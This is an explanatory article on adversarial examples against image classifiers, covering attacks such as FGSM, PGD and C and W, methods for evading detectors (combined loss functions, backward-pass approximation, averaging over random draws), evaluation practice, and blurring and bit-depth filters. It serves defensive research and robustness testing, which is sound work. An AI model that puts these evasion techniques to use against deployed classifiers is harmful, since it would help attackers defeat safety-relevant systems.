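# Defending image classifiers against adversarial examples by blurring inputs, PCA detection and inspecting activations

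## What an adversarial example is, and what a defender must specify first

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of photographs "ostrich" by adding patterns so weak that the paper shows them magnified tenfold. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace research on the underlying weakness back to 2004, when researchers began to show that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable.

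Random noise harms a classifier much less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

Defenders have responded by filtering the image before it reaches the classifier, by checking whether the image's statistics look natural, and by examining the values the network computes before its final output.

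### From pixels to a label

A greyscale image with n pixels is a list x of n brightness values, which most papers scale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three values per pixel. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

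h_i = ReLU(A_i · h_(i−1) + b_i), starting from h_0 = x

The values h_i in the hidden layers are the network's activations. The last layer produces the logits Z(x), one raw score for each class. Softmax turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest score.

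Training uses a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss, a measure of error, changes as each weight changes. The same computation can hold the weights fixed and give the rate at which the loss, or any logit, changes with each pixel. Suppose a classifier labels a four-pixel image "cat", with the score for "dog" 0.5 lower, and the gradient of dog's score minus cat's is (3, −1, 0.5, −2). Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises dog's score relative to cat's by 0.3. Changing all four pixels by 0.1, each in the direction that favors dog, raises it by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.65, which exceeds the 0.5 gap and changes the label to "dog".

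*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its explanation of adversarial examples on the fact that real images have far more than four pixels. If each of n pixels changes by ε and the average weight has size m, a linear score shifts by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, changing four pixels shifts the score by 0.02, while changing all 784 pixels of a small digit image shifts it by 3.9, even though each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases.

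*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) reports an objection by Tanay and Griffin to this "linear explanation". They argued that the score from the clean image also grows with n, so a larger n alone gives the perturbation no relative advantage. They instead attributed adversarial examples to class boundaries that lie close to the data and at a slight tilt to it, especially along directions in which the data hardly varies. Measurements of real networks are also mixed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the target class's logit along the straight line from clean image to adversarial example and found it close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the two images lie in different linear pieces of the network's function,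 and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. Both findings can be true, since a line made of many short segments may still be nearly straight. But the cause remained in dispute, so a defence that depends on one explanation risks failing if that explanation is wrong.

### Measuring the change

The perturbation is the difference δ between the altered image and the clean one, and its size, the distortion, depends on the norm. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. For δ = (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0.05), L0 is 3, L2 is √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.15, and L-infinity is 0.1. Other perturbations of the same four pixels rank differently under each norm:

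| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0.05) | 3 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| (0.3, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05) | 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Only the middle row meets a limit of one changed pixel, and only the last meets an L-infinity limit of 0.05. So a claim that a defence withstands "small" perturbations means little without a specific norm and limit. Carlini and Wagner say that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly.

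Papers also measure distortion in different units, which causes confusion. Some count brightness from 0 to 255, where a limit of 16 equals 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale. Szegedy and colleagues divide L2 by the square root of the number of pixels, so the distortion of 0.058 they report on a 784-pixel digit corresponds to an L2 distortion of about 1.6.

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes, such as trucks. ImageNet holds much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception v3, a classifier common in this literature, takes them as input at 299 by 299 pixels.

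### The attacks

A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label, and an untargeted one accepts any wrong label.

In the L-BFGS attack, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network assign a chosen label to x + r while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. That problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to minimise the weighted sum c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, target). They searched for the weight c that gave the smallest successful perturbation. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, but it is slow.

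Goodfellow and colleagues gave up smallness for speed. Their fast gradient sign method computes one gradient and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y is the correct label, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly ε, so the L-infinity distortion is ε. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read these digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, but changing pixels by a quarter of the brightness range would ruin a photograph.

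Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeat that step many times at a smaller size, clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value after each step. They changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, or ten steps for ε = 8. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the one-step method roughly halved Inception v3's accuracy at the smallest ε, but larger values lowered it little further until ε passed 32. The iterative method used finer perturbations and fooled the classifier more often for any ε below 48. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, note that the iterative method is equivalent to the L-infinity form of projected gradient descent (PGD), the name many papers use for it.

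*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes an untargeted attack that seeks the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label. For a linear classifier whose label depends on the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is r = −f(x)·w / ‖w‖², a step straight towards it. A deep network is not linear, so DeepFool approximates it by a linear classifier at the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes. It enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average perturbation had 0.19% of the L2 length of the image, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. Part of the gap arises because the fast gradient sign method used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, while DeepFool stops at each image's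 own boundary. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds for an MNIST digit on which L-BFGS needed more than four seconds.

The C and W attack, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2016, finds smaller perturbations still. It comes in versions for all three norms, and the name on its own usually means the L2 version, which minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

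Here t is the target class, and the inner maximum is the largest logit among the other classes. If "cat" has a logit of 5 and the target "dog" has 3, then f = 2, and gradient descent lowers f by closing the gap. The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must lead before f stops falling. With κ = 0, f stops falling once the two logits are equal, and the rest of the search only shrinks δ, so the result is a low-confidence adversarial example just over the decision boundary. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until dog leads by 20, which gives a high-confidence example but requires more distortion. A binary search chooses c, and a change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

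Using logits matters because the gradient of a loss built on softmax probabilities varied too much during the search for any single c to balance the two terms. It averaged about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one.

The attack reached its target on every image Carlini and Wagner tried. For randomly chosen targets, the mean L2 distortion was 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. Spread over all the values in an image, this is a typical change of about 16 brightness levels out of 255 on MNIST, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet. MNIST classifiers are therefore by far the hardest of the three to fool invisibly, so a defence tested only on MNIST has been tested only on the easiest dataset to defend.

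JSMA, which appears in older results, is a targeted attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. L0 is the natural measure of those changes.

### Transfer, and what the attacker knows

All these attacks need the gradient, and therefore the network's weights. An attacker without the weights can still exploit transfer, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Szegedy and colleagues made examples for an MNIST network with hidden layers of 200 units and fed them to one with hidden layers of 100 units, which mislabelled 20.3% of them. The larger network mislabelled 6.6% of the examples made for the smaller one. Random noise stronger than either set of adversarial perturbations caused no errors in these two networks.

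Those rates are modest, probably because the examples lay just over the first network's boundary. Carlini and Wagner tested the effect of confidence by training two MNIST networks, each on half of the data, and raising κ from 0. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily to nearly 100% at κ = 20. High-confidence examples therefore test a defence severely with little effort, even when its gradients are useless to an attacker.

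How much an attacker can do against a defended classifier depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three cases:

- An unaware attacker builds adversarial examples for the bare classifier and has no idea that a defence stands in front of it.
- A partly informed attacker knows the type of defence and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute in the same way, attack that, and hope for transfer.
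- A fully informed attacker has everything, including the defence's parameters, and can design an attack against the classifier and the defence together (an adaptive attack).

The literature calls these zero-, limited- and perfect-knowledge attackers, but papers define the terms differently. Biggio and Roli use "zero-knowledge" for an attacker who queries the system and learns from its answers, and who may be more dangerous than someone who has never heard of the defence. Definitions of the limited-knowledge attacker also vary. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), this attacker lacks the trained classifier. In their 2017 tests, Carlini and Wagner give the attacker access to the classifier and withhold only the detector when the two are separate networks, because they want to measure what the detector adds.

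### What the defender decides first

The defender must first choose which perturbations to defend against, by specifying a norm, a limit, and the route by which images reach the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier, so a camera between attacker and network does not by itself protect the network. The norm matters as much as the route. Akhtar and Mian describe an attack by Su and colleagues that changed a single pixel and reportedly fooled three networks on 71% of the images tested. A defence built for faint changes across the whole picture may not stop such an attack.

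The defender must also decide what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. Metzen and colleagues point out that access to a detector is a stronger assumption than access to a classifier, since users often see the classifier's output but not the detector's. That is fair, but keeping the detector secret protects less than it appears to if attacks built against a substitute also work against the real one. It is safer to plan for a fully informed attacker, and a defender who assumes less should explain what prevents the attacker from learning the rest.

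Finally, the defender must choose whether the defence should recover the right label or refuse the input. Some defences try to recover the label that the clean image would have had. Purification, for instance, processes the image to remove the perturbation before classifying it. A detector only labels the input clean or adversarial, so a person or another system must handle the inputs it rejects. Metzen and colleagues have in mind partly autonomous systems that could switch to human control. A refusal may be of little use if no person or fallback can take over in time.

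A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Both are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags every input has a perfect detection rate but also a 100% false-alarm rate. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested one detector design on CIFAR-10 and found that it flagged 70% of adversarial images but also 40% of clean ones.

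The defences differ in where they act. Blurring, other filters and learned denoisers change the pixels before the image reaches the classifier. Methods based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of images varies most and least, mainly examine the image's statistics, checking for unusual content in directions where clean images have almost none. The last family examines the activations in the hidden layers, where a change too small to see in the pixels may have grown large enough to measure. Methods that act in the same place can have different purposes. For example, a defender can blur an image to recover the correct label, or to raise an alarm if blurring changes the label.

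Early defences mostly tried to make the classifier label adversarial examples correctly. Two of these were adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training set, and defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner showed that those attacks had failed for numerical reasons, mainly because the distilled network's gradients had shrunk to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and their own attack succeeded on every image. Detection then seemed a more modest goal, since a detector doesn't have to work out what the image really shows. Within about a year, seven papers had proposed the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined and bypassed in 2017.

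## Deciding how the defence will be tested

A defence can be tested only against a specific claim about its robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give the example of claiming 90% accuracy when an attacker with full access may change each pixel by up to 0.031. They would assume that every attacker knows at least the classifier's architecture and training algorithm and can query it. They also object to limits on the attacker's computing time, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

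### Three tests, in order

Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors of 2017 against each of the three attackers. For the unaware attacker, they ran ordinary C and W examples through each defence. A defence that fails this test also fails against better-informed attackers, who can ignore their extra knowledge and submit the same images. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed. Some of the original papers had relied on the fast gradient sign method or JSMA, and most detectors that catch those attacks fail against stronger ones. The first test should also include high-confidence examples. Athalye and colleagues found that these defeated one activation-based detector without being adapted to it.

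The second test is an adaptive attack by a fully informed attacker. Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against it, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

The third test covers the partly informed attacker and measures how much protection the defender gets from keeping the parameters secret. The evaluator splits the training data in half, trains one copy of the defence on each half, attacks the first copy, and runs the resulting images through the second copy. The test is informative only if the defence passed the first test and failed the second test. If it failed the first, the partly informed attacker can use the same images. If it withstood a good attack by someone who knew everything, someone who knows less should fail too.

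A detector by Grosse and colleagues shows why all three matter. They retrained an MNIST classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial examples. The retrained network flagged 98.5% of the C and W examples from an attacker unaware of the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, they succeeded every time, and the mean L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Examples made on a substitute network fooled the real one 98% of the time at a distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had the defence. The transfer attack therefore needed much more distortion than the direct attack, but almost none of the increase was due to the defence.

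Carlini and Wagner also advise against testing on MNIST alone. Detectors originally tested only on MNIST tended to fail on CIFAR-10, and some failed there even against the fast gradient sign method. Finally, they ask researchers to release source code. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the code was not available, even on request.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that papers proposing defences should report untargeted attacks, because these are harder to stop than targeted ones. Papers proposing attacks usually report targeted ones, which are harder to carry out. ImageNet is a partial exception because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much.

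### Joining the classifier and the detector

Grosse's network has its own class for adversarial inputs, so an ordinary attack works on it unchanged. When the detector is a separate network, the attacker needs a wrong label and no alarm, and has two functions to deal with. Carlini and Wagner join them into one. Let Z(x) be the classifier's N logits and Z_D(x) the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the input. The combined function G keeps the N logits and adds one more score:

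G(x)_i = Z(x)_i for i = 1, …, N

G(x)_(N+1) = (Z_D(x) + 1) · max over j of Z(x)_j

Suppose the classifier gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 3. If Z_D = 0.2, the extra score is 1.2 × 5 = 6, which is the highest of the three, so G labels the image "adversarial". If Z_D = −0.2, the extra score is 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is lower than the score for "cat", so the label stays "cat".

The C and W attack can treat G as a single classifier. Suppose the target is "dog", and partway through the search the logits are 4 for cat and 7 for dog, with Z_D at 0.2. The original classifier already labels the image as dog, but the extra class's logit is 8.4, so the search continues until dog's logit is higher than both cat's and the extra class's. Carlini and Wagner used G to evade a second detector, a separate network trained by Gong and colleagues, on every MNIST digit at a mean distortion of 2.31. They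 also used it to defeat the hidden-layer detector of Metzen and colleagues.

The formula assumes that the largest logit is positive. If it were −5, a detector logit of 0.2 would give an extra score of −6, and G would treat a flagged image as accepted. An evaluator can avoid this by adding the same large constant to every classifier logit, which changes neither the label nor the softmax probabilities.

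G has this form because it keeps the scores on roughly the same scale as the logits. If the scores were badly scaled, no single c would suit the whole search, which is also the problem with a loss built on softmax probabilities. The attack would then fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence.

Carlini and Wagner ran into this themselves with a detector by Feinman and colleagues. It uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. The detector runs the image through the network many times (30 in their tests) with different parts switched off, and measures how much the output probabilities F_r(x) disagree:

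U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

If two runs give (1, 0) and (0, 1), U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both give (1, 0), U is 0. The detector flagged any image with U above 0.02. Carlini and Wagner first replaced Z_D in G with U minus this threshold, but the detector still caught 60% of their adversarial examples because U depends on softmax probabilities rather than logits. They then dropped U from the attack and averaged the ordinary C and W loss over several fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off. An image that every copy labels "dog" produces little disagreement. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

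The first loss was very misleading about the detector. Even so, this detector was the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner did not regard as completely broken. It raised the mean distortion of adversarial examples on MNIST from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people notice. On CIFAR-10 it made the distortion about five times larger, though still imperceptible.

### When the gradient misleads the attack

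A defence masks gradients when it leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. Adversarial examples still exist, but gradient descent cannot find them. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable.

A gradient-based attack can fail because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a filter rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and the classifier's score for the target is three times the rounded value. A pixel of 0.52 becomes 0.5 and scores 1.5. Raising it to 0.53 changes nothing, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack stops. Backward-pass approximation (BPDA in the literature) runs the real filter to compute the score, but computes the gradient as if the filter did nothing. It uses the classifier's own gradient at the filtered image, which is 3 here, so the attack keeps raising the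 pixel. Once the pixel passes 0.55, the filter gives 0.6 and the score jumps to 1.8. This works because a filter's output has to resemble its input if the classifier is to stay accurate on clean images.

If a step changes the input too much for this, the attacker replaces it with a smooth function that behaves similarly, again only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in the forward pass too was much less effective or failed outright. They used backward-pass approximation to attack thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. On CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity limit of 0.031, accuracy was 50% under the designers' own attack and 0% under the new one. The designers had also claimed 80% for a version with adversarial training. The new attack cut that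 to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

When a defence is random, the gradient from one draw may be of little help against the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how the defence draws its random values but not which ones it will draw. Against stochastic activation pruning, which switches off hidden units at random, they averaged ten gradients per step and reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero with perturbations of up to 0.031. The original test had taken only one step along one random gradient. Xie and colleagues defended an ImageNet classifier by randomly resizing and padding its inputs. Their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally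 impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

A third kind of masking occurs when a defence cleans the image with a long computation, and the gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through. The attacker can sometimes get around this by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged, and adjusting z instead of x.

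Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts all seven as circumvented, without separating out the partial break. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held up, but those claims were modest, at 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a perturbation limit of 0.031 and 15% for a limit of 0.015.

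### Adaptive tests that were too weak

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They took thirteen recent defences from the leading conferences, chosen to cover different ideas, and circumvented every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended model. The attacks used only known techniques, and all the defenders had supplied their code, so neither a lack of techniques nor a lack of code had prevented proper testing. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse, unchanged, an attack that had beaten an earlier defence.

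Tramèr and colleagues kept their attacks as close as they could to plain gradient descent, because simple attacks are easier to debug. If possible, they included every filtering step in the gradient calculation. For complicated defences, they looked for the one or two parts that mattered and attacked those. Some defences are designed to make gradients useless. For example, k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch which ones are kept. Against such defences, an attack that needs only the classifier's outputs may work better. For detectors, they often used a different goal. They picked a clean image of another class and altered the input until its activations at some layer matched that image's, which makes the altered input hard to detect from that layer.

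They also found losses that would have failed even with a perfect optimiser, because the lowest loss did not correspond to a successful attack. An attacker can easily write such a loss for a detector. Suppose the attacker minimises the classifier's loss on the target label plus the detector's score, and an image passes the detector if its score is below zero. An image with a classifier loss of 2 and a score of −10 totals −8. Another with a classifier loss of 0.1 and a score of −1 totals −0.9. Minimising the total favours the first image, which the classifier may still label correctly, over the second, which would have fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

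*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "perturbation waste" for an attack using up its limited distortion on a detector it has already evaded. Weighting the detector's score helps only if the attacker finds the right weight, which may change during the search. The paper's attack instead works on one goal at a time. At each step, it lowers the classifier's loss if the image doesn't have the target label, and the detector's score if it does.

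That simple version can go back and forth, with each step undoing the last. A second version removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradient is (3, −1) for the classifier's loss and (0, 2) for the detector's score. A plain step of (−0.3, 0.1) lowers the loss by 1.0 but raises the detector's score by 0.2. Removing the part of the step that lies along the detector's gradient leaves (−0.3, 0), which lowers the loss by 0.9 and does not change the detector's score.

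Bryniarski and colleagues tried both versions on four published detectors. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded with each detector set to a 5% false-alarm rate, using the better version where they ran both. The limits are measured in the L-infinity norm, and the earlier figures are for the 0.01 limit.

| Detector | What it examines | Earlier attack, 0.01 | New attack, 0.01 | New attack, 0.031 |
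|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Activations, for traces of a planted pattern | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense-layer analysis | Activations | 13% at most | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | Disagreement between two networks | 9% at most | 93% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

The steganalysis result is the least direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild that detector and replaced its original final classifier with a small neural network. The more elaborate attack is also not always better. Against dense-layer analysis at 0.01, the simple version succeeded 83% of the time and the more elaborate one 37%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying the method blindly.

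### Standard attacks and automated attackers

Few defenders are expert attackers, so a standard test would be useful. The best-known is AutoAttack, a set of varied attacks that needs no tuning, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It suits defences meant to recover the right label. Bryniarski and colleagues say that such automated tools are hard to apply to detectors, because the tools are not designed to evade detection.

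Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, use a two-stage attack to test their detector, a second network trained to check the classifier's predictions. AutoAttack first produces images that fool the classifier, then 80 steps of PGD adjust them to evade the detector as well. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, 57% of the examples that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. Two other adaptive L-infinity attacks gave almost the same figure, which is some evidence that none of the attacks got stuck.

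A C&W attack with an L2 limit of 3.0 got 96% of its examples past the same detector. This may partly reflect a looser limit, as well as the change of norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 distortion of only 1.7. On STL-10, whose images are normally 96 by 96 pixels, an L2 limit of 3.0 is tighter than a limit of 8/255 per value, and only 38% of the examples got past. A test across norms therefore needs to state how large the limits are relative to each other.

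Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can automate them. A model gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write the attack. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. In the paper's later conference abstract, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching examples and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what newer ones can do.

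The first version of the benchmark also shows where the agents failed. They worked in four steps: run the defence correctly, make it differentiable, try one fast-gradient-sign step, then iterate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences through the first step, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the fourth. It never found the right fix when a defence had obfuscated gradients, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Some defences may therefore have gone unbroken only because their code was hard to work with. Carlini and colleagues also had trouble with the code. They started with 211 suitable papers that had published code and got the defences from only 46 to run.

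An automated attack is therefore a cheap first test for a defender, costing about $0.50 to $4 per defence in the early runs. It saves a human expert some work if it succeeds, but its failure is little evidence that the defence is robust. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that researchers who protect language models often repeat the older mistake of reusing general attacks without adapting them to the defence.

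### Checks that reveal a faulty test

When an attack fails, the evaluator must find out whether the defence stopped it or the attack was broken. The most useful check is to remove the distortion limit. Accuracy should then fall to zero, because the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with an unaltered photograph of a dog. The attack should also get past a detector every time, provided the detector accepts some clean dog photographs. If an unlimited attack still fails on some images, its search for adversarial examples is faulty, and its results at smaller limits are unreliable too.

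Athalye and colleagues list this among several signs of masked gradients. A related sign is that the attack's success rate does not rise when the limit is much larger. Kurakin and colleagues' one-step attack on ImageNet plateaued in this way, even though their classifier had no defence. Another sign is that a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative search has got stuck. Evaluators can also sample at least 100,000 random points within the limit around an image. If any of them fools the classifier where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack needs improving.

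Attacks that don't use the defence's gradients should not beat a fully informed attack either. The thermometer encoding paper's results contained this warning sign before anyone broke the defence. Its adaptive attack left the adversarially trained version with 80% accuracy, but examples transferred from another network left it with 67%.

It also helps to monitor the optimisation. Vashagh and Razavi-Far recommend diagnostic indicators that distinguish true robustness from a failed search, and a check that every altered image stays within the stated limit. The four steps that the language-model agents followed can serve as a simple version of these diagnostics, since they show whether the problem is in running the defence, in its gradient or in the iteration.

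The way an evaluator combines several attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on the first two of four images and another fools it only on the third. Separately, they leave accuracies of 50% and 75%. Reporting the lower figure would still overstate the accuracy, because an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image, leaving only 25%. If the defender changes the defence in response, Athalye and colleagues require a new adaptive attack on the changed version.

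## Blurring and other fixed filters

A fixed filter applies the same rule to every image and needs no training. A defender can place one in front of an existing classifier without changing its weights.

### What blurring removes

A 3×3 mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of that pixel and its eight neighbours. In a colour image, it averages each of the three colour values separately. At the border, where some neighbours are missing, the outermost pixels are often repeated.

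Averaging is linear, so the filter acts separately on the clean image and on the perturbation:

blur(x + δ) = blur(x) + blur(δ)

How much of a perturbation survives therefore depends on its own pattern and not on the picture underneath. Suppose the perturbation is a checkerboard that raises one pixel by 8 grey levels and lowers the next by 8. A window centred on a raised pixel contains five raised pixels (the centre and the corners) and four lowered ones. The sum is 40 − 32 = 8, and the average is 8/9 of a level, so the filter has removed almost everything. If the perturbation instead raises every pixel by 8, the sum is 72 and the average is 8, so all of it survives. Stripes fall in between:

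| Perturbation of 8 grey levels | Size after a 3×3 mean filter |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 0.9 |
| Alternating stripes, one pixel wide | 2.7 |
| Alternating stripes, three pixels wide | 8 in the middle of a stripe, 2.7 at its edges |
| The same shift everywhere | 8 |

The filter removes fine perturbations, whose rises and falls cancel within a window, and lets coarse ones through. It also blurs fine detail in the clean image. A white line one pixel wide with a brightness of 240 becomes a dim band three pixels wide with a brightness of 80, and a sharp edge from 0 to 240 becomes a ramp of 0, 80, 160, 240. A classifier that relies on fine texture therefore loses some of the information it uses.

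A Gaussian filter also averages, but gives nearby pixels more weight. Its width σ sets how fast the weights fall, and pixels more than 3σ away have almost no influence. A median filter takes the middle value in the window. If eight pixels are 100 and the ninth is raised to 255, the mean is 117 and the median is 100, so the median filter removes an isolated spike that the mean filter would spread over its neighbours. But on a flat area, the median filter leaves the checkerboard unchanged, because five of the nine pixels in each window share the centre's value. The choice of filter therefore depends on which perturbation norm the defender has in mind.

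### Recovering the right label

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, used their detector, which examines hidden layers, to flag ImageNet photographs altered with L-BFGS, then tried the mean filter on the flagged images. They expected the filter to average out the positive and negative changes before the image reached the first layer. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes.

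| Input | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 86.5% |
| Adversarial images, no filter | almost 0% |
| Adversarial images, 3×3 mean filter | 73.0% |
| Adversarial images, 5×5 mean filter | 68.0% |
| Adversarial images, cropped to the object | 82.6% |

The cropping method comes from Luo and colleagues. The larger filter removes more of a fine perturbation but recovers fewer labels, probably because it also removes more of the picture. The comparison gives no result for filtered clean images, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 73.0% and 86.5% is due to surviving perturbation and how much to the blur. A defender should measure that first. Filtering only flagged images, as Li and Li did, means that the only clean images damaged are those flagged by mistake. Li and Li called the experiment "overly simplistic" and took it mainly as a sign that networks depend too much on very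 local detail.

A filter's measured success depends heavily on which attack it is tested against. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks using Normalizing Filters* (Gu, Yi and colleagues, 2019) compared filters on several attacks. On ImageNet, blurring raised Inception v3's accuracy to no more than 34.4% against the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. Against C and W examples, accuracy reached 70% to 81% with a median filter and 59% to 71% with a Gaussian filter. C and W examples have less distortion, so the filter has less to remove. Testing a filter only on the smallest possible perturbations therefore makes it look more effective than it is.

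CIFAR-10 images have so little detail that Gu and colleagues had to use a Gaussian filter with σ = 0.3. At that width, neighbouring pixels together get less than 2% of the weight, so the filter hardly changes the image. If such a weak filter corrects a label, the adversarial example must have been barely over the decision boundary.

### Rounding pixels to fewer levels

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of 2^b evenly spaced values:

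x → round(x · (2^b − 1)) / (2^b − 1)

Rounding each pixel to one bit (b = 1) turns values below 0.5 black and the rest white. This suits MNIST, where almost every pixel is already black or white. A black pixel that an attacker has raised to 0.25 goes back to 0, and the digit stays readable. Gu and colleagues found that one-bit rounding restored almost 100% accuracy on MNIST against attacks that change each pixel only slightly.

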